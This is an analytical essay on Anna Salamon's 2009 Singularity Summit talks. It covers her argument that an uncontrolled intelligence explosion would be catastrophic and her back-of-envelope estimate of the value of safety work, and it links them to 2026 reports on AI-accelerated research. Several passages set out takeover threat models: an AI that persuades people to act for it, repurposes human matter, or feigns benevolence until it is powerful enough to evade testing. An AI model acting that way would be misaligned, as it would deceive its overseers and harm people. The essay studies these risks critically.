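# Anna Salamon's Singularity Summit talks, 2009 to 2010: steering the intelligence explosion

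## The speaker, the summits and the surviving records

Anna Salamon gave the first and last talks at the Singularity Summit in New York in October 2009, when she was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit. In the first, "Shaping the Intelligence Explosion", she argued that machines able to build better machines could destroy or save what people value, depending on how people design the first of them. In the last, "How Much It Matters to Know What Matters", she roughly estimated how much good it does to work on that problem in advance by multiplying a few guessed quantities. Commentators later quoted the result as eight lives saved per dollar.

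Salamon gave these talks to a general audience. The most detailed account of the first talk from that day is a set of hasty notes. The quality of the records matters because some objections to Salamon depend on single words.

### The institute and its conference

In Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009), the reporter Stuart Fox described Salamon as a former NASA researcher. She was fairly new to the institute. The host introduced her as one of the latest additions to the research staff, according to notes that Bryan Bishop typed during the opening talk. Bishop posted them the same day in reply to Jata (2009), in *Singularity Summit*, a mailing-list thread for swapping notes. Salamon still gave the institute as her affiliation in January 2011, on an abstract she wrote with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, so she very probably worked there through 2010.

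Ronald Bailey covered the summits for *Reason* magazine. In a report excerpted in *Singularity Summit Postscript* (2009), he described the institute's purpose as working out how to create super-smart AIs that are friendly to human beings. The worry was that an AI with other values might regard people as matter better used as computing hardware. The institute is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes its author's embarrassment at mentioning the institute under its old name. The author had followed its work since 2006 and took it seriously, but the word "singularity" set off "insanity alarms" in listeners.

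The summit was how the institute presented itself to the public. According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, the institute founded it in 2006 with the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, and each year about 25 speakers talked over two days on subjects from robotics to regenerative medicine. The first was held at Stanford University. The audience grew quickly. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, put attendance at the second summit at about 600, and Bailey later gave a figure of about 900 for the fourth, where Salamon spoke. Myers (2009), in the Forbes report *Machine Intelligence*, put attendance at the fourth at "more than 800" and the price of a weekend ticket at $498.

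### Good's explosion and Kurzweil's curves

"Singularity" meant several things to the people in that hall, and Salamon's talk depends on only one of them, which goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control, a condition people often leave out when they quote the line.

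The argument has a gap. The definition implies that the machine could improve on human designs once, but an explosion requires each generation to find the next improvement before the difficulty of improving outruns its own ability. Good's famous passage offers no reason to expect this, though it calls the outcome unquestionable. Salamon and Bostrom (2011), in *The Intelligence Explosion*, were more careful. They wrote that such an explosion "may" follow, and set out to list the assumptions that would make it plausible and the evidence for each. Their process starts from AI merely comparable to a human, whereas Good needed a machine already far beyond one. It also ends with systems that far surpass biological humanity as a whole, while Good had compared the machine with any single person.

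Kurzweil's singularity is a different kind of claim. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, separated the two in an essay that MIRI (2007) first published on its blog. Yudkowsky called Kurzweil's school "accelerating change". Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so that people who expect the next few decades to bring about as much change as the last few will expect too little. Its strong claim is that the change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, which forecasters can extend into the future. (A third school, that of the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, holds that nobody can see past the arrival of minds smarter than ours.)

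Kurzweil's own talk in New York was a good example of the strong claim. According to Andy Ross's *Singularity Summit 2009*, a digest of press reports, Kurzweil told the audience that computing power had grown a trillionfold since 1890 and a billionfold in the previous 25 years, and that a single computer would match the human brain in storage and speed by around 2029.

According to Bishop's notes, Salamon said early on that she would not talk about Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) or other models of accelerating change, and she repeated this at the end of her first claim. She also listed the year in which AI arrives among the things nobody knows. David Wood, who blogged a summary the same day, also noted that her claims "don't depend on specific details of technology" (*Shaping the intelligence explosion*, 2009).

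This was a sensible trade. A sceptic who shows that chips will stop improving in 2015, or that brains are far more complicated than Kurzweil allows, undermines Kurzweil's date but barely affects Salamon's argument, which only requires smarter-than-human machines to arrive at some point. In exchange, she can't use the argument to tell the audience how long they have.

### New York, 3 and 4 October 2009

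The 2009 summit ran over a weekend at the 92nd Street Y in Manhattan, the first time the institute had held it on the East Coast. Michael Vassar, the institute's president, said in KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009* that the move opened the event to the East Coast and Europe, and that the programme would now include mind uploading, quantum computing, life extension and the future of the scientific method.

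Salamon appeared at both the start and the end of that programme. The timetable that a prospective visitor copied out in *Conference sessions* (2009) lists a five-minute introduction by Vassar at 9:00 on Saturday, Salamon at 9:05, and Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute at 9:35. Sandberg's subject was whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed software copy of a particular person's brain. Some thirty talks and panels followed, with speakers including Kurzweil on Saturday evening, the philosopher David Chalmers, the economist Robin Hanson and Thiel. On Sunday afternoon Yudkowsky spoke on cognitive biases and giant risks, then joined Thiel and the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey for a discussion. Salamon had the last slot, from 4:40 to 5:00.

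So the institute gave Salamon only half an hour to make the case that the problem exists and twenty minutes to say what solving it would be worth. The science blogger Razib Khan, who had talked with her before and knew her general argument, complained in *Singularity Summit 2009* that the opening talk was hurried. Bishop's notes support this. In them, she promises a whirlwind tour at the start, the notes on her fourth claim break into fragments towards the end, and she finishes by inviting people to catch her at the break.

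### San Francisco, 14 and 15 August 2010

The 2010 summit took place at the Hyatt Regency in San Francisco, in a ballroom that seated 1,100 according to the Lifeboat Foundation (2010). There is no record of a talk by Salamon there. None of MIRI's 21 entries for that year is hers. The institute's press release, reprinted with a dateline of 2 June in *The Singularity Summit* (2010) and in full in *Singularity Summit 2010 on Aug. 14-15 in San Francisco* (2010), does not name her among the speakers. We Blog the World (2010) previewed both days without mentioning her. *(Some) Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010) collects the first twelve videos, which feature Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Yudkowsky, but not Salamon. The *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* includes both of her 2009 talks but none by her from 2010.

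A name missing from any one of these sources is weak evidence that the person did not speak, because all of them have gaps. The chemist Ned Seeman was on the New York programme but is not in MIRI's list for 2009. The Singularity Institute (2009) announced the psychologist Philip Tetlock for New York, but he is not in the timetable. For 2010 the institute advertised Joe Tsien, who breeds smarter mice, but MIRI has no entry for him. The *Comprehensive List* omits Yudkowsky's 2010 talk, which MIRI lists, and includes a debate between the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski and the biologist Dennis Bray, which MIRI omits. Because the gaps differ from source to source, it is unlikely that every source would omit a talk by a member of the host's own staff.

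That year's theme also makes her absence less surprising. Vassar said in the press release that the conference was shifting to neuroscience, bioscience and cognitive enhancement, "the other route to the Singularity". Most of the programme went to people who worked on brains, parrots, prosthetics and regenerating mice.

Two events close to the 2010 summit could cause confusion. On the two evenings after the summit, a smaller meeting on moving minds to other hardware was held in the same hotel. The schedule from ASIM (2010) lists Randal Koene, Suzanne Gildert, Eugen Leitl and Mark Hamalainen as the first evening's speakers. In October 2010, Sandberg described a piece of Salamon's work under the title "How Intelligible Is Intelligence?", but nothing connects that title with the August programme, so it is no basis for assuming she gave a 2010 summit talk by that name. The only summit talks that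 can now be attributed to Salamon are the two from 2009.

### How far to trust the records

MIRI lists an audio file and a transcript for each of those talks. Volunteers typed many of the summit transcripts, as the comments under the *Comprehensive List* show, and their standards varied. One volunteer mentions rewording a talk by Bostrom to almost a third of its length. MIRI lists no transcript of Bostrom's summit talk, so that version may never have been posted. A transcript on such a list may still not be word for word, so any point that depends on exact phrasing should be checked against the audio.

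Press coverage is of limited help. The New Atlantis (2009), a journal whose blogger covered the conference live, has a short, unfriendly account of the closing talk that includes a couple of its input numbers. The blogger had trouble setting up on Saturday morning and watched the opening talk without blogging it, as The New Atlantis admitted later that day. Fox reported the opening talk but says Salamon called superhuman AI "inevitable", a word that neither Bishop nor Wood recorded. In Bishop's version, the arrival of AI depends on the assumption that science continues.

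Bishop's notes are therefore the fullest account from the day, but Bishop was typing very fast. Many of the slips are harmless. The notes give Moore's law as "Moorse' laws" and say that cats can't learn "quantum intelligence", where Fox heard quantum mechanics. A web copy of the notes, filed under Salamon's name, introduces another error by changing I. J. Good to "1. Good".

Other slips in Bishop's notes reverse Salamon's meaning. To suggest how far above humans intelligence might go, she brought up AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent. Bishop has her say that AIXI "can be run by computers". She almost certainly said "can't", because no computer can carry out the full calculation, which is why she called AIXI a theoretical toy. Where she asks whether a superintelligence would leave people alone as people leave ants alone, Bishop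 has her say it is unlikely that such a being "would be able to find a better use" for the atoms in us and the air we breathe, when she was arguing that it would find one.

In those two cases the context shows what she must have meant. It doesn't settle the third of her four claims, because both readings make sense there. In Bishop's list of the claims from the start of the talk, an uncontrolled intelligence explosion "would kill us" and destroy practically everything we care about. In the notes on her argument for the claim, it "could kill us". "Uncontrolled" here means that nobody designed the first powerful system to pursue goals that people endorse.

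Wood wrote "would". He and Bishop word all four claims so similarly that both were probably copying a slide, which makes "would" the better attested version of the claim as she displayed it. She may still have said "could" aloud a few minutes later, or Bishop may have misheard. According to the notes, practically any intelligence that its makers did not specifically design to spare us is "likely" to destroy us, which is weaker than "would" but closer to it than to "could".

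The difference affects what someone must show to refute her. "Could" requires only one believable route to disaster, so even a person who puts the odds at one in a hundred can accept it. "Would" makes disaster the normal result whenever nobody has done the design work. Taken strictly, a single plausible example of an uncontrolled AI that leaves people alive refutes the "would" claim, but not the "could" claim.

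## The argument that an intelligence explosion can be steered

Salamon argued in the opening talk that intelligence can radically transform the world and that an intelligence explosion may be sudden. She said an uncontrolled explosion would kill us and destroy practically everything we care about, while a controlled one could save us. She considered controlling it difficult but worth the effort.

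She first had to explain how anyone could know such things about machines nobody had built. She granted that the space of possible minds is huge and that human minds occupy only a tiny part of it. According to Bishop's notes, she compared talking about artificial minds in general to talking about all the animals that aren't starfish. But if the history of life were rerun many times, eyes would probably keep appearing, and so would ways of storing energy and digital codes like DNA or writing, because they solve problems that very different creatures share. Salamon wanted to make similar claims about AI, describing what many different systems would do because it is useful to them.

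### Why abler agents change more

Whatever an agent wants, the world is probably not already arranged in the best way to get it. Smarter agents are better at spotting improvements and finding ways to make them, so they rearrange more of the world. People started with stones and wooden tools and eventually built Starbucks. Physical weakness is not a great obstacle, since people with weak muscles built cranes, and an AI that controls only the pixels on a screen might persuade a person to act physically on its behalf.

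Salamon used AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, to suggest how far intelligence might exceed ours. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes and rules out those that contradict the evidence so far. It weights the rest by simplicity, giving a program n bits long a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ. Then it picks the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over the remaining programs. AIXI uses all of its evidence, and Salamon said it could watch a video clip of the auditorium and deduce the laws of physics.

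No computer can finish that calculation, so AIXI shows little about what a machine made of real parts could do. Salamon conceded this the following year in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, 2010), a paper for a philosophy and computing conference in Munich. They noted that the theory behind AIXI leaves open whether any equally general method can run on realistic hardware, and that for some physical processes there may be no faster way to predict the outcome than to let the process run.

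Her argument from evolution is better. Evolution raised intelligence slowly and blindly until, perhaps 100,000 years ago, brains were just good enough to support culture, and then culture took over. That would put humans near the bottom of the range of minds that can build on their own discoveries. She quoted Vassar: "Humans are the stupidest a system could be, and still be generally intelligent." It would be odd if the first species to enter that range had landed near the top. This gives a reason to expect that greater intelligence than ours is possible, but not that it is easy to reach.

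The last step in the argument is from change to explosion. General abilities and resources help with almost any goal. A child needs sleep, education and friends whether she wants to be a chemist or a doctor. Salamon argued that, past a certain point, the most useful thing an agent can do for almost any long-term goal is to build a smarter agent that shares that goal ("Smarter decides to make smarter", in Bishop's version).

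There is a catch. The ally is only worth building if it really does share its builder's goals, and getting a smarter mind to share your goals is exactly what the fourth claim calls difficult. An AI slightly smarter than its programmers would face the problem they faced. It might solve it, or avoid it by running more copies of itself, or sensibly decline to build anything smarter. If the problem is hard, prudent AIs have a reason to go slowly, and if it is easy, people have less to fear from the third claim. (An imprudent AI is no comfort, since it may build the ally anyway.)

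### How fast it could go

Some of Salamon's reasons for expecting speed concern hardware. A neuron takes about five milliseconds to fire, while transistors switch far faster, and an emulated brain with five times the hardware might think five times as fast. Another reason is that software can be copied, so only the first digital intelligence is hard to make, a point she credited to her colleague Steve Rayhawk. How much copying matters depends on what an AI costs to run. If the first one costs a million dollars a day, there won't be many. If it runs on an ordinary computer, there could be billions, earning money for AI research or doing the research themselves.

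Digital minds would also be easy to edit. Changing a human mind by upbringing takes twenty years and a lot of labour, often with unexpected results. Researchers could try a change to a digital mind in minutes, keep the variants that were best at mathematics or at earning money, and copy those across all the hardware. Finally, smarter AIs would be better at making AIs smarter, creating a feedback loop.

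Copying, editing and fast hardware explain why a population of AIs could grow and improve quickly once it existed. This becomes an explosion only if improvements feed back into further improvements, and Good's argument had a gap at that step. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a short institute paper, Salamon and her co-authors (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) granted that the easiest improvements come first. They still expected rapid progress, partly because the software might arrive late, when there was already more than enough hardware to run it. Surplus hardware is a reason to expect a big jump at the start, but it doesn't show that more jumps would follow.

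Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár took another approach to the question, asking how "intelligible" intelligence is. If it's highly intelligible, efficient general methods follow from a few simple principles, as in physics. If it isn't, a mind is a collection of special tricks, and improving it means finding more of them one at a time. An intelligible intelligence would probably arrive through a conceptual breakthrough with little warning, and AIs would then have a large advantage over people in designing better ones.

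Their evidence is mixed. Complex learning evolved separately in octopuses and their relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates, so it can't be very hard to evolve. Brain size correlates with intelligence across species and within humans, as we would expect if evolution can make animals smarter by adding more of the same brain tissue. But the correlation within humans is only about 0.35, which leaves nearly 90% of the variation unexplained. People are very good at seeing and navigating but poor at long mental arithmetic, which makes intelligence look more like a collection of specialised tricks. AI had advanced sometimes through general ideas and sometimes through specialised ones like Google's PageRank. Salamon and colleagues concluded that the evidence "weakly" favours an abrupt takeoff and called it extremely preliminary, which seems right.

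The paper also connects the second claim to the fourth. The more intelligible intelligence is, the more likely people are to understand a design well enough to show that it is safe. Steering is therefore most feasible in the worlds where the explosion comes suddenly. In the slow worlds, AI is a black box that nobody can show to be safe in advance.

By 2012 Salamon had become more cautious in her claims about speed. She and Luke Muehlhauser, a colleague at the institute, restated the argument in "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses* (edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues). They thought there was "a good chance" that vastly superhuman AI would follow human-level AI, but they declined to assume that AI progress would accelerate and left the debate over takeoff speed to others.

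A footnote in the chapter, drawing on work by the economist Robin Hanson, explains how steady automation could speed up research only modestly for a long time and then sharply. Suppose AI does a share p of the work of AI design in almost no time while people do the rest at their usual pace. The work then takes 1 − p of the time it used to, so research goes 1/(1 − p) times as fast. Raising p from 50% to 51% increases the speed-up from 2 to about 2.04. Raising it from 98% to 99% increases the speed-up from 50 to 100, and at 100% people no longer limit the pace.

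In his published reply to Muehlhauser and Salamon, Hanson doesn't dispute the acceleration. He thinks the growth of human capacity has long been accelerating in a few big jumps, from primates to humans, then to farmers, then to industry. Values change faster when capacity does, so people increasingly live alongside more powerful successors who want different things, and he thinks it matters little whether those successors are machines. Muehlhauser and Salamon had already answered a version of this in another footnote, saying that earlier conflicts threatened groups of people and this one could end the species. That is a fair answer about the stakes, but Hanson's stronger objection is to the remedy.

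By November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement), METR also saw no strong diminishing returns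 yet.

This is good evidence for the feedback in claim two, which was supported only by argument in 2009. It isn't evidence for a sudden explosion, because by the formula above, a doubling corresponds to automating about half the work, which is still on the flat part of the curve. It also counts against the pairing that Salamon and colleagues proposed, because progress has sped up even though today's large neural networks are black boxes.

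Salamon had asked how much warning people would get. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR judged it "plausible" that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. A threshold gives little warning if it is still unclear four months later whether models had crossed it.

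### What happens by default

Salamon argued that a powerful AI will rearrange matter to suit its goals. People, and the air and food they need, are one arrangement among a vast number, so they are unlikely to be the best one for the AI's purposes, and most ways of rearranging a person are fatal. She acknowledged a gap in this argument, which is that it needs to show that most of the rearrangements an AI would want are fatal, not just most of the possible ones. She therefore considered three reasons people give for thinking an AI would want to keep humans intact.

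Some people expect a powerful AI to keep humans as trading partners. Salamon replied that even an AI that wanted trading partners could make better ones out of the same matter. An old Apple IIe is still useful, but its metal and the desk space it takes up have better uses. An economist would object that trade benefits both sides even when one is worse at everything. That is true as long as the weaker side's property is safe, but Salamon's AI could take it. Her reply therefore holds only if the AI is overwhelmingly powerful.

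Others expect an AI to ignore us, as we ignore ants and bacteria. Salamon answered that people have interfered more with ants and bacteria as they have found better uses for things, and that a superintelligence would find still more uses. But ants still exist, and people mostly kill only the ones that get in the way. An AI would want every atom only if its goal had no natural stopping point. Such goals may be common, but Salamon mostly assumed this rather than showing it. Even so, an AI that wanted only most of the sunlight would still do us serious harm.

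The third hope is that an AI would absorb our culture and carry it on. Salamon thought the AI would be more likely to scrap our culture and start again, as programmers scrap obsolete spaghetti code. Dung beetles find dung delicious because of how their receptors work, and a designer can set receptors any way. She thought the appeal of curiosity, play and love also depends on how a mind is built, so an AI is no more likely to share these values by chance than aliens are to speak our language by chance.

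The problem with "happens to" is that nobody will choose an AI's goals at random. Most ways of piling up steel don't make a bridge, but that is no evidence about whether the Brooklyn Bridge will fall down. Designers aim for a tiny part of the space of possible minds, so the danger depends on how often they miss and how badly. Salamon's wording allows for this, since it applies only to AIs that nobody specifically designed to spare us. But then the number of possible goals adds very little to the argument. People still disagree about whether ordinary commercial care, where developers test a product and fix what goes wrong, is enough design.

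Yudkowsky and colleagues gave better reasons for doubt. Human values are extremely complicated, and people can't read them off by introspection, so designers may aim at the wrong thing. An unsafe AI might also act benevolent until it was powerful enough to stop pretending, so testing wouldn't catch it. These arguments are about engineers missing the target, as claim three requires, but they still depend on there being no second try. Bridge builders improved partly by learning from bridges that fell, and Salamon said that with AI "you do actually have to get it right the first time". That holds if the explosion is sudden, but claim two is only that it may be. In a gradual explosion, developers would see smaller failures first and could correct some of them. So the argument as she gave it supports "could kill us" much better than "would".

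The kind of AI that comes first also matters. Sandberg, who spoke next, expected it to be a copy of a particular human brain, and Popular Science reported his point that every later copy could be locked into the donor's personality. Salamon relied on brain emulations in her argument about speed, but an emulated person would be very different from a random draw from the space of possible minds. It would start with human tastes and affections, so it would pose a different sort of risk.

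### Choosing the first mind

Salamon thought that people could choose which intelligence explosion to set off, but could not control it partway through, just as nobody can control an atomic bomb while it is exploding. Possible minds are too varied to predict as a class, but designers need only one that they can predict and that reliably does what they want. Similarly, a bridge builder needs to predict how one bridge will behave, not every possible structure.

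She was clear that the AI would itself want the goal, rather than being kept in a cage. To explain why it would go on wanting it, she asked the audience to imagine a pill that makes you want to kill people. Bishop's notes break off there, but Yudkowsky and colleagues give the argument in full. Gandhi refuses the pill because he doesn't want to kill anyone and can foresee what he would do after taking it. For the same reason, an AI that can correctly predict the effects of rewriting itself should refuse to rewrite its goals, whether they are good or bad.

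Salamon also addressed the worry that a world optimised for human happiness would be pleasant but frozen, as in folk tales where a wish goes wrong. She said that if you would regret losing the open-endedness of life, then that world isn't optimised for your goals. The logic is fine, but it shifts the whole difficulty to writing down what your goals are.

Building such a mind may be harder than building a bridge, because bridge builders have a theory of loads and bridges don't redesign themselves. Yudkowsky and colleagues proposed guaranteeing only what an AI is trying to do, not what will happen as a result. Nobody could have proved by inspecting the chess computer Deep Blue that it would beat Kasparov, but an inspection might have shown that it was looking for winning positions. Because computer chips are almost perfectly deterministic, Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped for proofs that an AI's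 motives would survive even a million changes to its own code. Two years later, Muehlhauser and Salamon pointed out that brain-like or evolved systems may have no clear "slot" in which to put a goal, which would be an obstacle to this approach.

One good design may not be enough either, because a safe AI doesn't help much if another team releases an unsafe one a month later. Muehlhauser and Salamon used this point against rival proposals, such as confining an AI or building one that only answers questions. They argued that these would only delay the danger, whereas a friendly AI with enough of a lead could permanently prevent unsafe ones. Hanson replied that for the plan to work, either every team must adopt good values or the first team to succeed must stop all the others. He called people who want that much control over what their descendants value "value totalitarians", and doubted that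 such control was feasible or that anyone should hold the power it required. He still considered the plan one of the responses worth considering.

The most serious objection to claim four is that the one mind we need to predict must also come first and then govern the rest. This makes the task harder than "We only need to predict one mind" suggests.

Salamon called all this a tall order but thought people could make progress a piece at a time. She proposed research on what people value (moral psychology), models of prediction (theoretical computer science), human decision-making, and how to be sure of getting the design right. The institute's 2010 paper adds AI architectures that keep their goals while modifying themselves, safe forms of brain emulation, economic and game-theoretic models of how AI might grow, and better forecasting and international cooperation. In her closing talk, Salamon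 calculated how many lives were at stake.

### Steering and slowing down

In this talk Salamon proposed steering only through the goals of the first powerful system, and she took the speed of events as given. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to control the speed too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that developers need to "not only steer in the right direction, but also slow down enough". He proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and some pacing of the whole field. He still opposes a pause. Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that the law would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed the main training of its next model by at least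 six weeks.

A waiting period only makes sense if the explosion comes in stages with time to slow down between them, and the atomic bomb comparison implies that it doesn't. At the current rate there is still time to slow down, so Amodei's picture fits better than Salamon's on this point. But slowing down doesn't replace steering. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing capabilities so that risk prevention has time to keep up, which requires someone to be doing the prevention. Muehlhauser and Salamon came close to the same view in 2012, when they recommended that work on AI safety outpace work on AI capability.

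Critics doubt that the two levers together are enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that careful companies can make the risks very small. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists problems that an obedient, well-designed AI would leave open or make worse, including AI-enabled autocracies, new weapons of mass destruction, and the question of what people owe to digital beings. Salamon could reply that an AI with truly good goals would help with all of these, but then most of the difficulty is in deciding whose goals it should have.

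### How the talk went over

None of the four people who wrote about the talk at the time offered a counter-argument. Wood summarised it sympathetically but softened claim two a little, writing that "we can't rule out" superhuman AIs evolving very fast. Popular Science's takeaways were that people would lose a contest for resources because they would be up against something vastly smarter, and that even more care is needed than with nuclear weapons.

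The New Atlantis described the talk as a "fairly standard" speech about promise and peril, with more promise than peril, and summed up the peril as "what if we all kill ourselves?" That summary misses what was unusual in the talk. Salamon was warning about a machine that could use people's atoms for some unrelated purpose, rather than about people turning a weapon on one another.

Khan, who was already familiar with the argument, called the talk a qualitative analysis and found it "not too surprising". He complained that Salamon rushed the end, where she explained how to control an intelligence explosion and what research to do.

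## How the value of the work was calculated

Khan had called the opening talk qualitative. Salamon gave the numbers in the closing talk, which MIRI lists with the subtitle "A back of the envelope calculation". The programme Kittross (2009) posted a few days earlier listed its subject as "safety & ethics of AI", so some of the audience may have been surprised by how much of it was about how people choose what to do with their lives. Salamon reached her main figure about twelve and a half minutes into a twenty-minute slot.

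### The case for guessing

Salamon complained that people act from roles and habits more than from goals. According to The New Atlantis, she gave the example of people who spend four years in medical school because the role of doctor seems important to them, without doing even basic research on how salaries compare. The journal's blogger asked whether Salamon spoke at conferences because that maximised her income. That's a fair joke about the example, but it doesn't answer her argument, because a student who wants to save lives rather than get rich can also fail to check whether medical school is a good way to do it. She also gets less feedback than a student who wants money, because she never sees the people she could have saved by doing something else.

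Salamon's remedy was to write down rough estimates. About seven minutes in, she said that an explicit estimate is worth making even if it is inaccurate, but that nobody should trust it much. These principles are consistent if the purpose of a first estimate is to decide which questions deserve a second one. You can drop a question that seems hardly to matter, but if the stakes may be huge, there is reason to redo the calculation with better information.

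The talk's title refers to the value of that information. Suppose a donor has $1,000 to give to one of two charities. She knows one does ten times as much good per dollar as the other, but not which. If she picks at random, she does on average 5.5 times as much good as she would by giving the whole sum to the worse charity. If she spends $100 finding out which is better and gives it the remaining $900, she does nine times as much. The wider the gap between the options, the more it is worth paying to find out, and Salamon thought the gap between AI risk and most other causes was enormous.

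The blogger found this part "a strangely long wind-up" and asked whether Salamon thought she had invented utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that does the most good overall. But people can estimate consequences without believing that nothing else matters. For example, someone who believes in duties and promises still has to decide where to donate her money.

### Four probabilities

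A reader on LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality and AI, reused Salamon's inputs in *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*: an 80% chance that people eventually build AI (before dying out in some other way), an 80% chance that it kills us, a 40% chance that we manage safeguards, and a 30% chance that "current work will save us". A commenter words the second input more fully, as the chance that AI *without safeguards* kills us. This puts a number on the third claim of the opening talk.

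The chance that people build AI that would kill them without safeguards is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Multiplying that by 40% gives a 25.6% chance that people build such AI and manage safeguards. Multiplying that by 30% gives 7.68%, which Salamon presented as 7%.

This 7% is the chance that current work saves everyone. The New Atlantis took it for the risk from AI and guessed that it meant "a 7 percent chance of the world ending". That can't be right, because a higher chance of managing safeguards raises the 7%, but it should lower the risk. Salamon's inputs imply a far higher risk. If people fail to manage safeguards 60% of the time, the chance that AI kills them is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 38%, even with the current work included.

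Multiplying the probabilities only works if each one is conditional on the ones before it. So the 40% has to be the chance that people manage safeguards, given that AI is coming and would otherwise be fatal. The meaning of the 30% is less clear. It could be the chance that, if people do manage safeguards, current work is the reason. In that case current work accounts for 12 of the 40 percentage points, so Salamon was claiming that it raises the chance of safeguards from 28% to 40%. That is a large effect for a tiny field to have, but not a ridiculous one to claim.

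But the 30% could also be the chance that current work produces the safeguards, whether or not someone else would have produced them later. In that case, 7% overstates the benefit of the work, because some of the people it counts as saved would have survived anyway. The reader's label for the input fits both meanings.

### From 7% to 800 lives

Seven per cent of about 7 billion people is 490 million expected lives, or nearly 540 million with the unrounded 7.68%. Salamon told the audience that they could divide this up and get "per half day of time, something like 800 lives", and about the same for every $100 of funding. The claim was also on a slide, so she had planned to make it. The funding figure works out to eight lives per dollar, or 12.5 cents per life.

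Neither The New Atlantis nor the LessWrong reader gives the amount of effort she divided by, but it can be inferred from the other figures. At eight lives per dollar, 490 million lives correspond to about $61 million and 540 million to about $67 million. Equating half a day with $100 puts a working year of 250 days at $50,000, so the total would be between 1,200 and 1,350 years of work, or roughly fifty people working for twenty-five years. She may have calculated her results another way.

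It does help show whose funding she meant. Salamon didn't name a recipient for the $100. The LessWrong reader took the 7% to be the chance that the institute's own current work would save the world, and Salamon encouraged that reading by ending, according to The New Atlantis, with an appeal to fund AI research and the Singularity Institute. But $60 million was 240 times the $250,000 that the institute was trying to raise in the summer of 2011, half of it in matching gifts. If Salamon had divided by a few million dollars, she would have got a hundred or more lives per dollar. The most natural explanation is that she divided by the funding for all work of this kind, from any source, over many years. Her lives-per-dollar figure then applies to the institute only if its dollars do as much as the average dollar in the field.

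The calculation leaves out nearly everyone who might ever live. Bishop's notes on the opening talk mention 6.7 billion lives "plus all potential progeny", but the closing calculation uses only the 7 billion. (The LessWrong reader writes the stakes as "7billion lives times n" without explaining n, which cancels out of the post's comparison.) If Salamon had counted even ten future generations of the same size, she would have gotten about 88 lives per dollar. Leaving out future generations was sensible with a general audience, because it avoids an argument about whether preventing someone from existing is a loss comparable to a death.

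The 7 billion works as a rough guess at how many people will be alive when AI arrives, rather than a count of those alive in 2009. Salamon left the date open, and if AI comes sixty years after her talk, most of the people it threatens weren't born when she spoke. The number also counts an eighty-year-old and a baby equally, whereas charities that save lives cheaply mostly save young children. An estimate in years of life would therefore make the work look somewhat less cost-effective by comparison.

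### "The bargain seems robust"

Salamon told the audience not to trust the calculation too much, because it contained many simplifications and estimated figures, and said that if the stakes might be high, they should recalculate more carefully. Then she said that she had talked about the estimate with a lot of people and "the bargain seems robust". Assuming a soft takeoff, in which AI rises gradually to superhuman ability, might make the result ten times lower, but it would still be an unprecedented amount of good for a little money or time. (Salamon later said that she would no longer call a calculation like this robust.)

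A reader can distrust the number and still trust the conclusion. If a bridge seems able to carry a hundred times the weight of your car, it doesn't matter to you whether the right figure is fifty. The test is therefore how far the result can fall before the work stops being a bargain.

Halving all four probabilities divides the result by sixteen, to half a life per dollar, or $2 a life. In the same year, the charity evaluator GiveWell expected one of its recommended charities, VillageReach, to save lives for under $1,000 each. A sceptic using Salamon's method could reach a similar price by putting 10% on each of the first three inputs and 1% on the last. That gives a 1-in-100,000 chance that current work saves everyone, or 70,000 expected lives, at about $900 each given the implied total of $61 to $67 million. Someone who found the subject far-fetched might well choose numbers that low or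 lower, and Salamon's discussions with "a lot of people" may not have included many such people.

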